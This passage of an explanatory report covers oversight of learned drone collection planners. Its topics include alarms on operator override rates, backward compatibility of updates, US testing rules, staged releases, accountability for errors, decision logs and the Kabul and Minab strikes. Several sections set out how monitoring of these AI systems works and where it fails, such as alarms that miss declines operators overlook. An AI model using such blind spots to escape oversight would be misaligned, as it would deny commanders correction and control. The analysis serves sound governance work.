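An alarm on any of these measures must not go off because of ordinary variation. Suppose operators normally override 5% of the four-drone team's 1,152 daily assignments, or about 58. If overrides are independent, an alarm that sounds above 80 a day would go off by mistake about once in 20 months. If the true rate rose to 8%, the alarm would sound on about nine days in ten. If it rose only to 6%, the chance of an alarm within a week would be less than even. A lower limit would catch the smaller change sooner but cause more false alarms. If the planner's choices got worse and the operators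 failed to notice, they would not override it more often, and the alarm would miss the decline.

### Why a better planner can make a worse team

An update can improve the planner and still disrupt the people who supervise it. Suppose the old version chooses correctly in 90 of 100 situations and the new one in 94. The new version fixes nine of the ten old errors but makes five new ones in situations where operators had learned to trust the planner.

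Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (situations both versions get right) / (situations the old version got right)

Here C is 85/90, or about 94%. A perfectly compatible update would score 100%, meaning that it made no new errors.

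Suppose the operators had learned to check the ten situations that the old planner got wrong and accept its choices in the other 90. If they corrected every error they checked, the team was right in all 100. The new version makes four more correct choices than the old one, but five of its errors are in situations the operators don't check. If they keep the same habits, they accept those five errors, and the team is right in 95.

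Operators who check less well may still gain from the update. If they correct a share c of the errors in the situations they check, the team gets 90 + 10c right with the old version and 94 + c with the new one. The update makes the team worse only if c is above 4/9 (about 44%), so the operators who understood the old planner best lose the most.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect with paid online workers, who had to decide whether objects were defective. For each object, a worker could accept the software's answer or work out the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working it out earned nothing. The software was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could discover, such as failing on every blue square.

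After 75 of the 150 objects, the researchers raised the software's accuracy to 85%. Teams' results improved when the update introduced no new errors. When it did introduce new errors, teams did worse than they would have without an update, because the workers had to learn again when to trust the software.

At those payments, the operators in the earlier example would earn $3.60 per 100 situations with the old planner, $2.60 with the new one until they changed their habits, and $3.76 once they knew exactly where the new one failed. If adjusting took 100 situations, they would need another 625 to make up the loss. The four-drone team would pass that number in about 13 hours. But a collection staff could take far longer to adjust than the online workers, who learned after every object whether they had been right.

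The researchers also retrained models that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although every new model was more accurate than the one it replaced. The updates were large, from 200 training examples to 5,000, so a routine update to a mature planner may well be more compatible.

A developer can reduce new errors by adding a penalty during training:

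total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A higher λ makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. In these tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility could mean a much larger loss. For a drone team, the compatibility score should count whole-team assignments, not each drone's separately.

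A follow-up paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), fitted the penalty to individual users. The benefit varied widely, and some versions made the trade-off worse for some users. Personalized versions would also be awkward for a planner whose supervisor changes every shift. A simpler measure is to tell operators where the new errors occur. If four of the five are at river crossings, a short briefing could prevent most of the harm.

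### What US testing rules require

The manual from December 2024 is the most specific of the US requirements on retraining. It covers AI-enabled systems generally and isn't limited to weapons. For systems within its scope, the Department of Defense requires:

- criteria that trigger new testing after a system enters service
- measures to evaluate again when the system gains new sensors or data feeds, or the threat changes
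- a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may call for more tests
- a statement of when, how and how often developers train the models, with the tests that follow
- support for detecting drift and for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode

These duties match much of the update procedure, but the manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until testing methods mature. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train VISTA and the other learned drone planners in this field. The manual can therefore cover unarmed collection software, but it does not cover the planners that are hardest to test. Those planners would presumably still need ordinary operational testing under the manual's parent rule, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which covers the Department of Defense's systems and services in general.

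The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems has a different gap. It covers systems that learn and act physically, but not "human decision aids that do not physically act". It is also advice, not a directive. On a plain reading, the two documents apply as follows:

| Planner | Testing manual (required) | Autonomy guidebook (advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from labelled past plans, recommends assignments to a person | Covered | Not covered |
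| Trained by reinforcement learning, recommends assignments to a person | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, moves drones itself | Not covered | Covered |

Another guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for ongoing evaluation as developers refine a model. The department's research office goes further on its website, describing fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past" for systems designed to keep evolving. This supports testing after release, but a commander still needs to know which version of the planner is in use.

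The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) applies to all three planners in the table. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should stop a contractor from replacing a planner unannounced. The memorandum doesn't require the approving official to be the commander who uses the planner, or specify which tests that official must see. It also gave agencies 120 days from June 2026 to submit standard testing methods, including methods for keeping high-security AI systems reliable in service.

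### Learning what the operator wants

Some software infers what the operator cares about from a few examples and uses this to change its objective during a mission, without changing its policy. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) built such a system for drones that search for missing people. An operator sketches areas on a map, marks places to visit or avoid, and adds phrases such as "Go north of the neighborhood". The software combines these with data on trails and tree cover to estimate the value of every place on the map, and adds that value to the planner's ordinary reward.

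Ten public safety experts, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried the new method on a simulated search of 39 square kilometres. The resulting maps matched the experts' priorities at least as well as those from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a person's goals from their choices. The new method needed about a tenth of the data and computing time. This is good evidence that experts can convey priorities quickly, though a wilderness search has no enemy trying to exploit those priorities.

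Software can infer restrictions too. Haije (2019), in *Learning Human Intention for Taskable Agents*, had three people teach a simulated reconnaissance drone how they wanted it to work in different situations. Models trained separately for each person predicted their restrictions with an average F1 score of 0.95, from 128 data points. An F1 score combines the share of restrictions a model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.60 without information about the situation, so the same person wanted different restrictions in different situations. Three people are too few to show how well this would work for a military staff.

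A few examples often fit more than one objective. Suppose a collection manager sends drones to three places, each with a road and a river crossing. The software could infer either that roads matter or that crossings matter, because each would explain all three choices. If it infers that roads matter, it may later send a drone along a highway with no crossing. Asking the manager about one road without a crossing would help more than a fourth example like the first three, because only the road without a crossing would distinguish the two objectives.

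Approving an inferred objective therefore means approving the software's interpretation, so the approver needs to see that interpretation. A useful display would show the inferred values on a map, the assignments that follow from them, and a few cases where rival interpretations lead to different plans. The approval should also cover how much each new input may change the values, because a planner that keeps inferring them is still learning, even if its policy is fixed. It learns from the operator, whose priorities may differ from those the commander approved. The force should write down legal limits and enforce them with a runtime check, since even a model that scores 0.95 will miss some restrictions.

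### Slow updates and untested ones

Retesting takes time that an enemy can use. In a September 2026 speech, Hegseth said the war in Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out that models in the field benefit from retraining on recent data, but that testing one version can take longer than building the next. They also warn that small changes to the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. They would keep the reviews but place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that review runs alongside development. Their subject is weapons, but early advice could also prevent late and costly corrections to a collection planner. The advisers would work at each company's discretion,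 so they couldn't replace independent testers.

A staged release is another way to save time. In an invented example, four drone teams each find five launchers a day with the old planner. A sound update would raise this to eight, and a faulty one would lower it to two. The staff can recognise a faulty update after two days and revert. Over ten days, the teams would find:

| Plan | If the update is sound | If it is faulty | Average if 10% are faulty |
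|---|---|---|---|
| Test for all ten days before release | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Release to all four teams at once | 320 | 176 | 306 |
| Release to one team for two days, then to the rest | 302 | 194 | 291 |

The staged release keeps most of the benefit and, if an update is faulty, cuts the loss from 24 launchers to six. It works less well if the fault takes weeks to appear, or appears only when all four teams use the new version.

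Current US policy on counter-drone systems leans towards speed. In a memo signed on September 28, 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had issued a "corrected copy" by November 10.

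The memo doesn't govern collection planners, but a time-limited approval would suit a staged release. The "material change" test would be harder to apply. Retraining can alter every number in a neural network while hardly changing what it does, or it can make its behaviour much worse in one rare situation. A force would have to define a material change by behaviour, for example as any new violation of a limit or a compatibility score below 98%.

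Counting launchers also misses the worst errors. An untested planner might fly a drone across a border or report a farm vehicle as a launcher shortly before a strike, and reverting to the previous version two days later would not undo either error. A force that wants fast updates should therefore keep its border rules, radar limits and checks on findings in separate software that retraining can't alter, and require a full review before anyone changes it.

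## Who answers for a collection error

Reverting to an older version stops a faulty planner from making new mistakes, but somebody still has to explain the ones it already made. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It is separate from causation, because a person can cause an error without doing anything wrong.

### Five kinds of error

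A planner can miss a threat, collect information unlawfully, cross a border without permission or lose an aircraft. It can also supply faulty or old information that leads to a strike on the wrong target. No single rule assigns everyone's duties in all five cases, but this would be a reasonable division:

| Error | Commander | Collection manager | Operator | Tester | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
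| Missed threat | Sets priorities and accepts known gaps | Points out unwatched areas | Reports gaps the display shows | Measures how often areas go unwatched | Discloses known weaknesses | Investigates and corrects the cause |
| Unlawful collection | Orders only what the law allows | Checks the legal basis | Stops and reports it | Tests whether the limits hold | Builds in limits and deletion | Runs independent oversight |
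| Border crossing | Decides whether to allow any crossing | Keeps the planner's map current | Turns the drone back | Tests with faulty navigation | Supplies a runtime check | Answers to the other state |
| Lost aircraft | Decides how much risk is acceptable | Weighs the risk against the information | Watches fuel and threats | Tests in bad conditions | Reports and fixes faults | Compensates people hurt on the ground |
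| Faulty or old information used in a strike | Has the target verified before approving | Passes on the data's age and any doubts | Reports contrary signs, such as children | Measures false alarms | Keeps dates and sources attached | Investigates, compensates and prosecutes crimes |

The state's responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires military aircraft to have permission to fly over another state's territory. The Hague Convention of 1907 makes a state at war responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation if it breaks the rules of land warfare.

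Blame for a missed threat can be hard to assign because the sensor's failure is often only one cause. On March 1, 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Radar had not detected the drone, and a loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes earlier. The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, and the readable parts of its report recommend no discipline, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

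Some survivors and families disagree. Soldiers said they had seen intelligence before the war that put the location on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. An officer who survived complained to Congress that leaders had ignored warnings about the post's thin fortifications. Nobody has publicly linked a learned planner to the attack. The dispute is mainly about who put the soldiers there and how well they were protected, and a better account of the radar would not settle it. Similarly, if a drone team misses a launcher, whoever left a base undefended may be more at fault than anyone who worked on its planner.

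### The rules in force

The main US policy is NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). In this memorandum, dated June 5, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 and rescinded its associated guidance. That guidance presumably includes an October 2024 framework that prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others.

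Under NSPM-11, commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for not using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and for respecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The clause clearly covers a planner that spies on US citizens, but it would be a stretch to apply it to a missed launcher or a lost drone. The ordinary chain of command is accountable for those errors.

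The White House also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how a system works and its results, and correct it when necessary. A staff that found a bad assignment in the log and corrected the next one could meet this definition, even if nobody had approved the bad assignment beforehand. The memorandum also creates no right that an injured person could enforce in court.

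Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, generally doesn't cover unarmed collection. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so a planner that only moves cameras falls outside it. The boundary is less clear if an armed drone collects the intelligence or if the planner passes targets straight to a weapon. The directive covers weapon systems that find and track targets for an operator, so a military could not avoid it by calling part of such a system a collection planner.

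NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive. No revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline or what any new version says about collection. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

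The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new doctrine describes a future shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI exclusively. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Even if this is true of targeting, the Pentagon may not count the choice of which area to watch as a critical decision.

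Auditors have found reasons to doubt that the department follows its own six tenets of responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which process surveillance or identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The division that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

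Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 also can't show how common the problem is. But a planner that nobody monitors would fail even the loose test of controllability in NSPM-11. Congress could impose firmer duties. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a bill that went to the Armed Services Committee.

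US intelligence-oversight rules in Executive Order 12333 (1981) and the Pentagon's Manual 5240.01 (2016) restrict the collection of information about "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents. An intelligence unit may intentionally collect such information only for an authorized mission, and must use the least intrusive method feasible. Under the manual, information is collected as soon as a unit receives it, even if the unit does not keep it. A planner could therefore cause unlawful collection before any analyst looks at the information.

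Pentagon Directive 5148.13, from 2017, requires personnel to report any "questionable intelligence activity", meaning any that may break the law or the department's intelligence policies. This duty applies whether a person or a program pointed the camera. But personnel can report only what they notice, and they may never look at much of what a planner collects.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses how well the ministry has put its responsible-AI practices into effect. Those practices rest on five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires clear human responsibility for an AI system's outcomes, with defined means of control throughout its life. The principles also cover unarmed systems, so they apply more directly to an area missed during collection than NSPM-11 or Directive 3000.09 does. The ministry also has Responsible AI Senior Officers, but an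 officer who oversees good practice across an organisation is unlikely to know why a particular drone left an area.

### Is anyone responsible for a choice nobody foresaw?

Suppose the developer retrains the four-drone planner, independent testers pass it and the commander approves the new version. The next morning, the commander raises area 1's weight from 10 to 18, which is within the approved range. Together, the two changes leave area 6 unwatched for six hours when the old version, with the old weight, would have watched it. A launcher drives into area 6 and fires on a nearby base.

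In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible in cases like this. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may act in ways neither could predict. Here, the developer did not choose the new weight, and the commander did not know that it would interact badly with the retraining.

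However, people can foresee a risk without foreseeing each event. Suppose tests showed that the new version leaves an area unwatched for at least six hours in 1% of missions. Nobody could say which missions these would be, but over 100 independent missions the chance of at least one would be 63%. A commander who approved the planner knowing that figure accepted the risk. If the testers never tried the new version with different weights, they can be asked why. Matthias's gap remains where reasonable testing would not have revealed the problem, and there are far fewer of those cases than cases that surprised somebody.

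Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible, and rejected all three. The programmer can't determine what an autonomous machine will choose, and may have warned the buyer of its limits. Blaming a commander who could not control the machine would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

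Sparrow's argument is weaker for collection. The planner left area 6 unwatched, but the enemy decided to fire. A staff that refuses to use the planner and assigns four drones by hand may also leave more areas unwatched. The argument is stronger if the planner's mistake leads the commander to bomb the wrong vehicle, but even then the commander still decides whether to strike and can demand better evidence.

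Other writers reply that responsibility can remain with commanders and institutions. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility should be shared along the chain of command, because military and civilian leaders set the conditions in which a machine acts. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious harm by autonomous weapons, even where nobody had the intent needed for a war crime. On these views, the commander answers for approving the planner and the state for how its armed forces bought, tested and used it.

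This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can answer for the six hours. But responsibility can be shared among so many people that nobody changes anything, unless a named person is responsible for each decision. Under US military law, a service member can be individually at fault for dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty that they knew about or reasonably should have known about. A military tester who skipped a required test could meet that standard, while a commander who relied on an apparently complete report probably would not. Civilian contractors mostly answer through their contracts and the civil courts.

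The developer's duties may also be narrower than they appear. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI helps them write, and requires human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rule is clear for code, but retraining can alter a planner's behaviour without changing its code.

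The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because in her account the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

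The operator supervising area 6 is in this position. Over six hours, the planner made 288 assignments. As in the earlier veto example, the log shows an opportunity to object to every one, but the operator may have had time to check only a quarter. Automation bias may also have made the operator less likely to question them. If the display never marked area 6 as empty, the operator could have checked all 288 and still missed the problem. An investigator who concludes only that the operator failed to intervene would leave the planner and the display unchanged.

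*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for human control that can be judged before anything goes wrong. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting. Under "tracing", at least one person involved in the system's design or use must both understand what it can do and appreciate that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

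The staff could test tracking by running both versions of the planner with an urgent need to watch area 6. If the old version sends a drone and the new one doesn't, retraining has made the planner less responsive to the commander's reasons. The result also depends on whose reasons count, because the commander of the threatened base may value area 6 more than the commander who set the weights.

An investigator could test tracing by asking the approving commander, before they see the incident report, to explain how retraining might change the planner's response to a new weight. A commander who understood this and approved the version meets the condition. One who saw only an overall test score probably doesn't, even if they signed the approval. The test would be more useful before approval, when the commander could still ask for a better briefing.

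### What a log must hold

A log needs enough detail to replay the decision, meaning that an investigator can run the same planner on the same information and get the same choice. For a team of drones, that includes:

| Record | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The exact policy file on each drone, with the versions of its map and runtime check | Which software made the choice, and whether the team was mixed |
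| The weights, limits and approvals in force, with names and times | Whether the choice was within what people had approved |
| Every observation and message, with the times of sending and receipt | Whether a drone acted on old information |
| The policy's memory and any random numbers it used | Why the same observation might lead to a different choice |
| The score of each option, the proposed action and the action carried out | Whether the planner, the runtime check or a person made the final choice |
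| What the display showed, for how long, and what the operator did | Whether the operator had a real chance to intervene |
| The reason for the last retraining, its data and the test results | What people knew when they approved the version |

Investigators need the original scores because a replay can differ from the original run. Different computer chips may round numbers slightly differently, so if area 1 scored 7.000001 and area 6 scored 7.000000, a rounding error could reverse the choice. An investigator who had only the replay might conclude that the planner had chosen to watch area 6.

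Each drone should keep its own log, because a radio failure may prevent it from sending records to the ground. If an enemy shoots the drone down, the last few minutes of the log may be lost, so the drone should also transmit a shorter record whenever it can. The logs need protection from later changes, and preferably someone other than the developer or the unit under investigation should provide it. The logs may contain images of protected people, so the legal limits on keeping intelligence apply to them too.

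A successful replay shows which information and software produced the choice, but it doesn't give a readable reason for it. Investigators can still change one input at a time to see whether the choice changes. If restoring the old weight brings a drone back to area 6, the weight change affected the choice.

### Dividing the six lost hours

Investigators can use the same approach to estimate how much each change contributed. Suppose they simulate the mission with and without each change and find:

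| Retrained version | New weight | Coverage lost in area 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 hours |
| Yes | No | 2 hours |
| No | Yes | 0 hours |
| Yes | Yes | 6 hours |

The retraining alone loses two hours, the weight change alone loses none, and together they lose six. The extra four hours come from the combination, so there is no obvious way to divide them.

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 for dividing a total among contributors. It adds them one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds. If the retraining comes first, it adds two hours and the weight change adds four. If the weight change comes first, it adds nothing and the retraining adds six. The averages, called Shapley values, are:

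Retraining: (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 hours

Weight change: (4 + 0) / 2 = 2 hours

The values add up to the six lost hours, and each change gets half of the four hours that came from combining the changes. The values depend on the simulator because the log records what the drones saw on the routes they flew, but not what they would have seen on other routes. The investigators should therefore run each of the four cases many times and report the range of results.

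These Shapley values measure causal contribution, not blame. Blame also depends on what a person had a duty to do, what they could have known and whether they could have acted differently. The commander set the new weight within the approved range, perhaps for a good reason. If the commander had instead raised it to 40, beyond that range, without asking for a test, the hours lost might be the same, and so might the Shapley values, but the commander would be much more at fault.

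A person can also be at fault without appearing in the calculation. A tester who skipped testing the new version with different weights doesn't appear, because the tester changed neither the planner nor the weights. The same is true of a duty officer who saw a warning after one hour and could have prevented the other five by reverting to the old version.

The results also depend on how investigators count the causes. Suppose they divide the retraining into the developer's work and the tester's release of the new version, both of which were necessary. There are six possible orders for the three causes, and the development and the release each get 2 hours 20 minutes. The weight change gets 1 hour 20 minutes instead of two hours, so the commander's share falls by a third even though the commander did nothing differently. Investigators could reasonably use these numbers to decide which part of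 the system to fix first, but the numbers would be a poor basis for deciding whom to punish.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. No learned planner is known to have been involved. The US military had intelligence that Islamic State was planning an attack and might use a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed one such car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid group. The strike team probably mistook containers of water for explosives.

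Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. He found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team had hours of video but did not correct its original mistake, because it interpreted each stop on the basis of that mistake. The video also showed a child about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that a separate team challenge the conclusions of those planning a strike.

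This was mainly an error of interpretation. The sensors followed the intended car, so better collection tasking alone might have produced only more video of the wrong man. A separate team would have provided corroboration that another picture of the car could not.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, said he was "fully responsible" for the strike. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted senior commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone. The Pentagon argued that the process had broken down, but that no individual had committed misconduct or been negligent. The head of the aid group objected that the military had killed ten people and held nobody accountable.

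The Kabul strike is evidence that a responsibility gap can arise without learned software. People made the decisions and a commander accepted responsibility, but no individual was punished. There was still some accountability, because the institution had to explain itself and recommend changes. With a learned planner, investigators would also have to work out why it chose each view, and they could more easily end up blaming only the process.

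### Minab, February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Reported counts of the children killed range from about 120 to at least 123. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work.

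Officials told Bloomberg News that the Pentagon had found that old intelligence, dated images and too much reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. They spoke anonymously and the Pentagon had not released its report at the time, so others can't yet check their account against the evidence.

The school had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images from 2017 showed walls separating the two. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reported that a US analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database used to prepare targets. Officials reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database, so the evidence that the site had changed did not reach the people who needed it.

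The AI was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sources and helps staff prepare targets. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school. Some personnel at US Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some users were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

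Staff also had little time to find the error themselves. Preparing a list of proposed targets took hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of this work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The same officials said nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had reviewed the site. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the underlying intelligence for signs that a target should be disqualified. One person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies.

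This suggests that a force should name the person who checks the age of each piece of intelligence, though it doesn't establish that a learned planner chose what US sensors watched before the strike, or that AI was the strike's main cause. In the table of duties, the collection manager passes on the data's age and the commander has the target verified. Neither can do so properly if a warning is in a separate system, so whoever is in charge of connecting those systems also has a duty.

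The public may have to wait for a fuller account. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had put off a related intelligence review. By October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some officials said it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Since the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, it could delay the deadline by keeping the investigation open.
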